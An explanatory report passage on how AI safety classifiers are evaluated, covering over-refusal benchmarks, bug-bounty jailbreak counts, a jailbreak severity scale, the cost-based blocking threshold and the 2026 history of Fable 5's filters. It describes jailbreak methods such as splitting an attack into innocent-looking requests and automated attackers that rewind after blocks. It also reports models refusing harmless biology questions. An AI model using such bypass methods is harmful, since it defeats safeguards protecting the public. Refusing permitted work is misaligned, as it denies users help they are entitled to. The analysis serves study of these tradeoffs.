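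Ordinary traffic also contains few of the requests that confuse filters most, so researchers create harmless prompts that look alarming. XSTest, released in 2023, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program. OR-Bench is a later and far larger set of machine-written prompts. In a review of earlier tests, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's tests of 32 models found a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones.

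A model can do well on a set of harmless prompts by answering everything, so newer tests also include harmful prompts. Two from 2025 are FalseReject, which covers 44 categories of harm, and FORTRESS, which pairs adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with benign counterparts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extends this pairing in biology with 47 bundles of three prompts each. The prompts in a bundle share the same task and framing and differ only in their level of biological risk.

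*RefusalBench* states in its subtitle that the refusal rate "misranks" models. An invented example shows how this can happen. One model refuses all 47 of the riskiest prompts and no others, while another refuses 47 prompts spread evenly across the three risk levels. Both refuse a third of the prompts, but only the first model's refusals depend on the level of risk.

Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, need a different kind of test because the danger may be in the materials rather than the request. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test, BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine research tasks and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard.

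According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested exceeded 50% on both. The headline score is a harmonic mean, an average that stays low unless both parts are high, so a system that refused everything would score zero.

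LatchBio notes that the benchmark couldn't separate the classifiers from the other layers of each system, which limits what can be learned about filters from these tests. Testing a model without its classifiers, the opposite problem, is also common. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists an over-refusal rate of 0% on harmless prompts about sensitive topics, or 0.34% with the standing instructions used on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional classifiers, so the rates are a poor guide to how often Fable 5.1 would turn down users' reasonable questions.

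*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous outside test, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, to Opus 4.8 and to Fable 5 with its classifiers on. Opus 4.8 answered every question, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

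With 15 questions per subject, the rates are rough. A filter that blocked 82% of high-school biology questions would still have about a 5% chance of blocking 15 out of 15. Blocking none of the 15 computer security questions is likewise consistent with a true block rate anywhere from zero to about 18%. But the gap between biology and philosophy is far too large to be chance. The test also reflects Fable 5 before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August.

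DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who counted Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which means refusals affected at least 37.6% of the questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of "under 5% of sessions", because few sessions consist of graduate-level science.

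### BioTIER

The most detailed test of refusals in biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts of BioTIER by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The researchers sorted them into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance, with 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. SecureBio thinks models should refuse these for all ordinary users.
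- Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern, with 149 prompts on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology, with 144 prompts that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes deliberately come close to the risk boundary, for example by asking for widely known facts about bioweapons.

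Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. If the service returned a code for a refusal or a content filter, they counted the response as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained the specific content the user had asked for. A full answer with warnings counted as an answer, while vague remarks counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed in about 96% of cases.

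Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 prompts that the models were supposed to refuse, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The best open-weights model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%.

Measured as a classifier, Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96.4% and a false positive rate of 23.7%. The false positive rate doesn't predict how often a biology student would be refused, because the wrong refusals clustered in the themes close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats them as errors of judgement at the edge of risk, not as a blanket refusal of biology.

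Whether a block or a miss counts as an error depends on whose policy is used to judge it. BioTIER scores every model against SecureBio's taxonomy. A developer that deliberately blocks extra requests as a safety margin, or allows more dual-use research than SecureBio recommends, loses points even if its system follows its own policy perfectly. BioTIER is therefore useful for comparing companies, but less useful for checking whether a particular classifier does what its developer intended.

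The scores also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

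The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the service around the model, but in July nearly all of them did, which suggests that Google had switched on a filter. Gemini caught many more dangerous requests in July, with almost no increase in wrong refusals. This is evidence that safety in biology can improve without making models less useful to ordinary users. Gemini still missed about a quarter of the dangerous prompts, though, and these may include the ones that are hardest to separate from legitimate science.

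BioTIER's topic labels also showed a weakness that many models share. One theme, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A model can therefore score 95% overall even if its safeguards hardly work on one theme.

The prompts are single questions in English with no attempt at a jailbreak, and a response counts as an answer even if it is inaccurate. A combined score also can't show which layer refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a separate test in which an agent had to evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's full safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, and OpenAI then supplied a version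 that refused every request. Testers who saw only the complete system would have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after OpenAI replaced the early version.

### Counting misses

Wrong blocks are easier to find than misses in live traffic, because the filter logs what it blocks and users complain, while missed requests are never flagged. Developers can measure recall, the share of harmful requests a classifier catches, on a collection of known examples. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's collection. But such a test doesn't measure how often a classifier misses requests that aren't in any collection, and attackers look for those.

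So companies pay people to attack the system and record how long it takes them to succeed. Hours of testing are weaker evidence than they seem. More than 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's 2025 prototype produced no universal jailbreak, while 339 experienced participants in the later public demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been just as easy to break, at an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, attackers would still have found none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. These two results therefore can't show that the prototype was more robust.

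In the demonstration, attackers got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, though it could have patched them in ordinary service.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public reward programme that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one per 330 hours. Such totals also count an amateur's hour the same as a specialist's.

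Another approach is to divide successes by attempts, which corrects for some filter designs facing far more attacks than others. For the four designs that Anthropic compared in 2026, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 2 in 226,000, 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000.

A rate of one success in 198,000 attempts isn't the chance that a determined attacker will succeed, because an attacker needs to find a working method only once and can then reuse it until somebody notices. The person who broke Anthropic's final design took 30 hours. Against the oldest design, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. A motivated person can spend that long in a week. Attackers can also lower the rate by submitting thousands of trivial variations, without the filter being any stronger.

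The count leaves out some successful attacks. No paid participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the first two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

It isn't always clear what should count as a miss. Fable 5.1's system card describes tests in which a company called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks on publicly known software flaws. The company reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work, finding and fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that looked educational or defensive, and never showed Fable 5.1 the whole plan.

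Four of those ten sessions ended with a working attack, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed each request, so the classifiers made no error. The safeguards still wouldn't have protected a company whose server was attacked this way. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little. But a count of classifier errors can't include this kind of harm.

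Automated attackers can repeat the same test on each new version. Anthropic has one that can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. It can see when the filter has blocked it and rewind the conversation to try another route. The security company Gray Swan ran its own attacker on Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

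### How serious a miss is

A count of successful jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that produces a textbook exercise and one that produces a new weapon. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but it and the government had no agreed scale for comparing their views.

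That summer Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with other companies. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than they could with the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

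Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and language-model skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Knowledge of computer security belongs under capability gain, so a jailbreak can be trivial to use and still not help a professional hacker.

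Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon.

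Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Two of its hypothetical cases are set at that time and assume that no other tool could find the flaw, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. In another case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets essentially the same output. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

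The Amazon bypass is a real example of this. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack on one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A tally of misses would count the bypass as a success against the strongest filters Anthropic had released, even though the attackers gained almost no new capability.

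Measuring harm by what an attacker gains beyond what rival systems already offer makes sense, but this baseline creates problems. A jailbreak's severity score can fall without any fix because a competitor releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards. If several companies release equally capable models, each could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the others already offer. The developer also usually knows the most about its model and has an interest in a low score. Rules for who does the scoring and which rival systems belong in the baseline would therefore matter as much as the axes.

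A jailbreak's severity can also rise without any change to the model, for example when a confidential technique leaks and its discoverability goes from 0 to the maximum. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which it describes as easy to find, easy to use and universal, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. That finding doesn't show how many less severe jailbreaks there were.

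## How the blocking threshold is chosen

A developer that has measured how often its filter blocks harmless requests and misses harmful ones still has to decide how many of each error to accept. A simple rule from decision theory sets the threshold by how bad each kind of error is. Developers can rarely apply it exactly, because nobody knows how much harm a miss would do. But the rule explains why a careful developer might block a request that is almost certainly harmless, if a miss would be much worse than a wrong block.

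### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let L be the loss if the system lets a harmful request through, and B the loss if it blocks a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected loss from allowing = p × L

expected loss from blocking = (1 − p) × B.

Blocking is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + L) > B, so the rule is to block when

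p > B / (B + L).

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff drops to a 1 in 10,001 chance of harm, or about 0.01%. The system should then block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though 4,999 out of 5,000 such blocks will be wrong.

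The rule applies to each request separately, so a threshold should be judged by the least suspicious request it blocks, not the average one. In the invented service with 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 added 160 wrong blocks for each extra harmful exchange caught, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 added nearly 24,000. If missing a harmful exchange is as bad as 10,000 wrong blocks, only the first reduction is worthwhile. If it is only as bad as 100 wrong blocks, neither reduction is worthwhile.

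### Why a fallback justifies more blocking

A wrong block does less damage if the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for the user as no answer, the cutoff becomes 0.1B / (0.1B + L), which is about 0.001% when L is 10,000 times B. The developer can then justify blocking requests that are ten times less likely to be harmful. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it launched Fable 5, describing an answer from Opus 4.8 as a far better experience than an outright refusal.

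Attackers get the weaker model's answer too, so a fallback doesn't prevent the whole loss. If W is the loss that the weaker answer still causes, and F is the cost of wrongly sending a harmless request to the weaker model, the rule becomes

p > F / (F + L − W).

When the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the stronger one, L − W is small, and rerouting inconveniences users while preventing little harm. Subtracting W probably made little difference for Fable 5, at least in cybersecurity, because Opus 4.8 built a working Firefox attack about a tenth as often as Mythos 5 did. If harm is proportional to that success rate, L − W is 90% of L, and the cutoff rises only from 0.0010% to 0.0011%.

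A fallback to a weaker model also affects some users more than others. Someone who wants a symptom explained may not notice the difference between two strong models. A virologist who pays for the strongest model because the weaker one can't do the work loses nearly as much from a fallback as from a refusal, but a single threshold applies to both users.

### Why the rule is hard to apply

L, the average harm from a miss, is the biggest unknown. Most people who ask for something dangerous would never carry it out, some would fail, and others could get the same help elsewhere, but a very few might cause a disaster. L averages over all of these people. Two sensible analysts could disagree about it by a factor of 1,000, which would change the cutoff by about the same factor. The cutoff is 0.1% if a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks, and 0.0001% if it is as bad as a million.

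The victims of a cyberattack usually have no connection to the company that runs the model, while wrong blocks annoy its paying customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A company that looked only at its own revenue might therefore set the threshold too high. It might also set the threshold too low if it feared that a harmless but embarrassing jailbreak would prompt regulators to step in.

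The rule also works only if p is a real probability, meaning that, for example, 1% of the requests that score 0.01 turn out to be harmful. Classifiers often aren't calibrated this way, because developers usually train them on data that contains far more harmful examples than live traffic does.

Suppose half the training examples are harmful. A request from that mix that scores 0.91 is about ten times as likely to be harmful as harmless. In live traffic where only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence raises the probability that a request is harmful about tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, which is the 0.01% cutoff from the first example. A threshold of 0.91 can therefore be very cautious, even though it seems to require near certainty.

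A developer can correct for the difference if it knows how common harmful requests are, but checking the correction takes a lot of work. To find ten harmful requests in a group where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000. If they mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones, they would count about 1,000 harmless requests as harmful. Attackers also try to make harmful requests score low, so a score that is well calibrated on ordinary traffic may be badly wrong for a jailbreak.

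### Two substitutes for the rule

In practice, a developer can fix one of the two error rates and accept whatever the other turns out to be.

One way to choose the threshold is to set a limit on the share of harmless traffic that the classifier may block. The developer then lowers the threshold until the share blocked reaches that limit. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. In the invented service, a limit of 0.05% gives a threshold of 0.7 and a recall of 95%.

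The right budget depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after responding. It reports results at a false positive rate of 1%, which would be very high for a filter that blocks. In monitoring, though, a false alarm leads to some extra checking and doesn't interrupt the user, so B is much smaller. At the 1% rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both systems missed.

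The other way is to set a minimum recall. The developer decides what share of known harmful examples the filter must catch, then raises the threshold as far as that allows. For the invented service, a minimum recall of 99% requires a threshold of 0.4, which results in 100,000 wrong blocks instead of 5,000.

A budget is easier to check than a minimum recall because the developer can measure it on ordinary traffic every day, while a recall measurement is only as good as the collection of harmful examples behind it. If harmful requests become harder to recognise, a filter with a fixed budget misses more of them, and nobody may notice. A developer that requires a minimum recall and keeps its test collection up to date has to lower the threshold instead, and users complain about the extra blocks.

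Either choice implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block, even if the developer never states it. Choosing 0.7 over the other two thresholds in the invented example makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as 160 wrong blocks and no worse than about 24,000. A fixed budget suits spam or insults, where a few more misses do limited damage. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, a minimum recall seems the better starting point, if the developer keeps adding new attacks to the test.

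### Thresholds that customers set themselves

For more ordinary kinds of unwanted content, some companies let their customers choose the threshold. Google's Gemini API, which developers use to build products on Gemini models, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the developer can block content rated low or above, medium or above, only high, or none at all.

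According to Google's documentation from late 2025, these four filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. The model can still refuse a request itself, and Google keeps some protections that developers can't switch off, such as those against child abuse material.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, using a scale of 0 to 7 for text. Customers decide how their own software responds to the rating. Microsoft also applies a filter with the same four categories to the models it hosts. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, this filter by default blocks prompts and responses rated medium or high. Customers can make it stricter or more lenient, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn it off completely.

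Judging a message by how likely it is to be harmful can lead to the opposite decision from judging it by how severe the harm would be. "You're an idiot" is almost certainly an insult, but a mild one. A vague remark about waiting outside someone's house is probably innocent, but it would be serious if it were a threat. A filter based only on probability is more likely to block the insult, while one based only on severity is more likely to block the remark. The cost rule needs both because it weighs the probability of harm against the size of the loss.

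Customers are well placed to choose the threshold when the classifier's mistakes mostly affect them and their own users. For example, a homework app for children and a publisher of crime novels should have different thresholds for violence. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and a customer would have little commercial reason to accept extra wrong blocks to prevent that. Model developers therefore have good reason to set the thresholds for such requests themselves.

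### The safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin follows the same reasoning as the cost rule, but without numbers. Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of behaviour. If the filter blocks a wide band of probably harmless requests, a jailbreak like this may unlock only something in that band. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as this minor kind.

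A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores a little too low, and it leaves some distance between the first thing an attacker can unlock and anything really dangerous. It can't protect against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

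| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
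| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false positives |

The first category contains activities that help attackers much more than defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from antivirus software. In the second category, the difference between a professional test and a crime is who does the work and whether they have permission.

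The third category makes it hard to say what counts as a wrong block. Anthropic doesn't consider these activities very worrying and expects to allow many of them, yet it chooses to block a large fraction. An engineer blocked from scanning a public server would call that a false positive, while someone applying Anthropic's rules could call it the intended result. A published fall in false positives could look larger or smaller depending on which of these blocks the company counts.

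Anthropic decided which software flaws to let Fable 5 find based on what other companies' models could do. It wanted to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find. If many models could find a flaw, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find and fix the flaw too, because defenders generally gain more from such discoveries than attackers do.

In the cost rule, L should include only the harm that the answer would add. If an attacker can get the same answer from another model, L is close to zero, the threshold B / (B + L) is close to 1, and almost nothing is worth blocking.

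But the rule is awkward to enforce. A classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it, and compare that with the abilities of models it has never seen. The boundary also moves when a competitor releases a better model. The same policy wording might then allow Fable 5 to find flaws that Anthropic had considered too dangerous a month earlier.

### How Fable 5's filters changed during 2026

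A filter can block fewer harmless requests because the developer raised the threshold, changed what the policy prohibits or improved the classifier. Of these changes, only raising the threshold makes the filter miss more harmful requests. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in 2026 and usually gave more detail in its announcements about wrongly blocked requests than about missed ones.

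At the 9 June launch, Anthropic made the safety margin in cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, it mostly changed the boundary, extending it from a few weapons topics to almost the whole field.

A low threshold and a broad boundary may look identical to a user, but a developer can raise the threshold by changing one number, while narrowing the boundary means retraining the classifier.

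At launch, Anthropic had some evidence that the cybersecurity filter missed little. In one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, even when testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The launch announcement gave no comparable miss rate for biology.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that the reported bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws.

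Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially halt. The argument is strong with regard to thresholds, because no useful threshold eliminates every miss, and a rule that punishes even minor misses effectively forbids releasing the model. The government's side is harder to assess because the public account of its reasons comes mainly from Anthropic.

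The order also showed that a miss can harm the developer and the public to very different degrees. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model because of a bypass it considered minor. Developers therefore have a reason to block even harmless requests that might look bad in a report to the government.

**Return, 1 July.** The replacement classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocked routine coding more often. Anthropic had improved the classifier against one attack, but this affected ordinary programmers much as a wider safety margin would have. Anthropic doesn't seem to have moved the boundary of what it meant to block, since it considered the behaviour borderline and had already meant to block it.

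The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic's announcement didn't give an overall miss rate for either the old or the new classifier, or say how much wrong blocks increased. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both versions and found them extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't show how much protection users gained from the extra interruptions.

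**Biology update, 7 August.** The rewritten biology rules described harmless uses in detail and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

The drop seems to come from both a clearer boundary and a better classifier. Anthropic kept its policy of blocking dual-use research but allowed many more of the harmless requests that the first version had blocked as a precaution. A higher effective threshold could also explain part of the drop.

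The miss rate is again missing. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks in a test, 20 of them for dangerous requests, and the new filter causes 150. Fallbacks would drop by 85% whether those 150 included all 20 of the dangerous requests or only 15.

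**Fable 5.1, 1 September.** Axios reported that the new model cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60%, and cited the 85% reduction for biology alongside it. The 85% is almost certainly the August reduction, not a second one, because Fable 5.1 uses the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's system card.

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity rule so that Fable 5.1 would let anyone search for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read. It would still block searches in compiled programs, the version that computers run. Attackers often lack the source code of the software they target, which its defenders usually have. A classifier can also detect which version a user has supplied, so this rule is much easier to enforce than one based on what every other model could find.

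The September rules let Fable 5.1 identify flaws in source code and write inputs that demonstrate them. They would have permitted much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, so output that could count as a miss then could count as good service under the new rules.

The new boundary also reduced mistaken blocks of defensive work that Anthropic had always meant to allow. When searching for flaws was prohibited, ordinary requests to repair code were close to the boundary. Moving the boundary put them further from it, so the classifier was less likely to flag them.

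Anthropic chose what it called a "wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 was more capable. The comparison seems to be with Opus 5, whose filters triggered less often. Despite this caution, wrong blocks fell compared with Fable 5, which suggests that the new boundary and retraining, rather than a higher threshold, caused most of the drop.

Anthropic published more about misses this time. It reported that the classifiers caught every known harmful example and that Fable 5.1 was about as hard for its automated attacker to beat as Fable 5. The testing company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. These results are fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't get the reduction simply by letting more attacks through. They aren't conclusive, because a perfect score on known examples doesn't rule out a decline on harder attacks.

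Fable 5.2 (9 November), the latest version, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more from the model to the company's recently expanded access programmes. Such programmes can give professionals fuller access without changing the threshold for everyone else.

### Holding the model back

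A developer that doesn't trust its filter can also delay the model's release until the filter improves. Anthropic estimated that this would have taken weeks or months for Fable 5's biology filter.

By a rough comparison, the wide margin was better than a delay. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, every user would have had to use an older model for every task. With the filters, users fell back to an older model in under 5% of sessions. If all sessions were equally valuable, users lost less than a twentieth of the benefit they would have lost from a delay over the same period. Biologists gained much less from the early release because the filters blocked most of their work.

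Delaying a model's release prevents public misuse that its filters would sometimes miss. Releasing early is worthwhile only if the benefit to users is greater than the expected harm from those misses. As models become more capable, the benefit and the harm both grow, and the harm may grow faster.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

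News coverage tended to conflate the release pause, which was about classifiers, with another decision in the same essay. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect the models customers could already use.

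Anthropic could presumably have released the newer models behind an even wider safety margin, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Amodei doesn't discuss that option in his brief explanation, but it probably has two problems. Widening the margin means lowering the threshold, which helps only if dangerous requests score at least slightly higher than harmless ones, and a good jailbreak can remove that difference. A lower threshold also blocks more of the work that makes a new model worth paying for, particularly in programming, where ordinary debugging can resemble a search for flaws to attack.

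Amodei also doesn't define the standard in his explanation. It could be a minimum recall, a number of hours the filter must withstand skilled attackers, or a limit on wrongly blocked requests. Without a published figure, people outside the company can't tell how far the classifiers fell short, or whether a later release means the classifiers improved or Anthropic accepted more risk.

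## What happens after a request is flagged

Once a score reaches the threshold, the system can respond in several ways, and each leaves the user with a different amount of help.

| Response | What the user sees | Capability left |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A notice and no answer | None for that request, though the user can reword it |
| Stopped response | The start of an answer, then a cutoff | Whatever the model had already written |
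| Fallback | A full answer under a weaker model's name | The weaker model's |
| Hidden weakening | An answer that looks normal | Less than the full model's, by an amount the user can't know |
| Action against the account | A pause or loss of access | None from that model until access returns |

After a refusal, the user knows what happened and can try another company's model. If the system weakens its answer without saying so, the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. Falling back to a weaker model usually leaves the user best off, provided that model can do the job.

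Action against an account has the widest effect, because it also affects later requests that no classifier would flag. It usually depends on a pattern of behaviour, which the developer needs records to identify. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Account history can also affect whether a particular request is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is reducing wrong blocks partly by considering "account trust signals", which it doesn't list. The same question might therefore be blocked for one account but not another.

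### How Anthropic's fallback works

At launch, every visible Fable 5 fallback went to Opus 4.8. By autumn 2026, the replacement model depended on the subject of the request, and the newer Opus models also had fallbacks.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
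| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked outright |

Distillation means training a rival model on this one's output, and the filter looks particularly for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

The routes differ because a model can be too capable in one subject and not in another. Fable 5's flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 because, as Anthropic explained in August, Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own filter, which sends requests for exploits or penetration tests to Opus 4.8. That is presumably why Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests skip Opus 5.

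Anthropic's apps automatically switch a flagged request to a weaker model unless the user has turned this off. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged request is still in the conversation and can set off the filter again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. The weaker model's own safeguards may also block the request, and then the user gets no answer.

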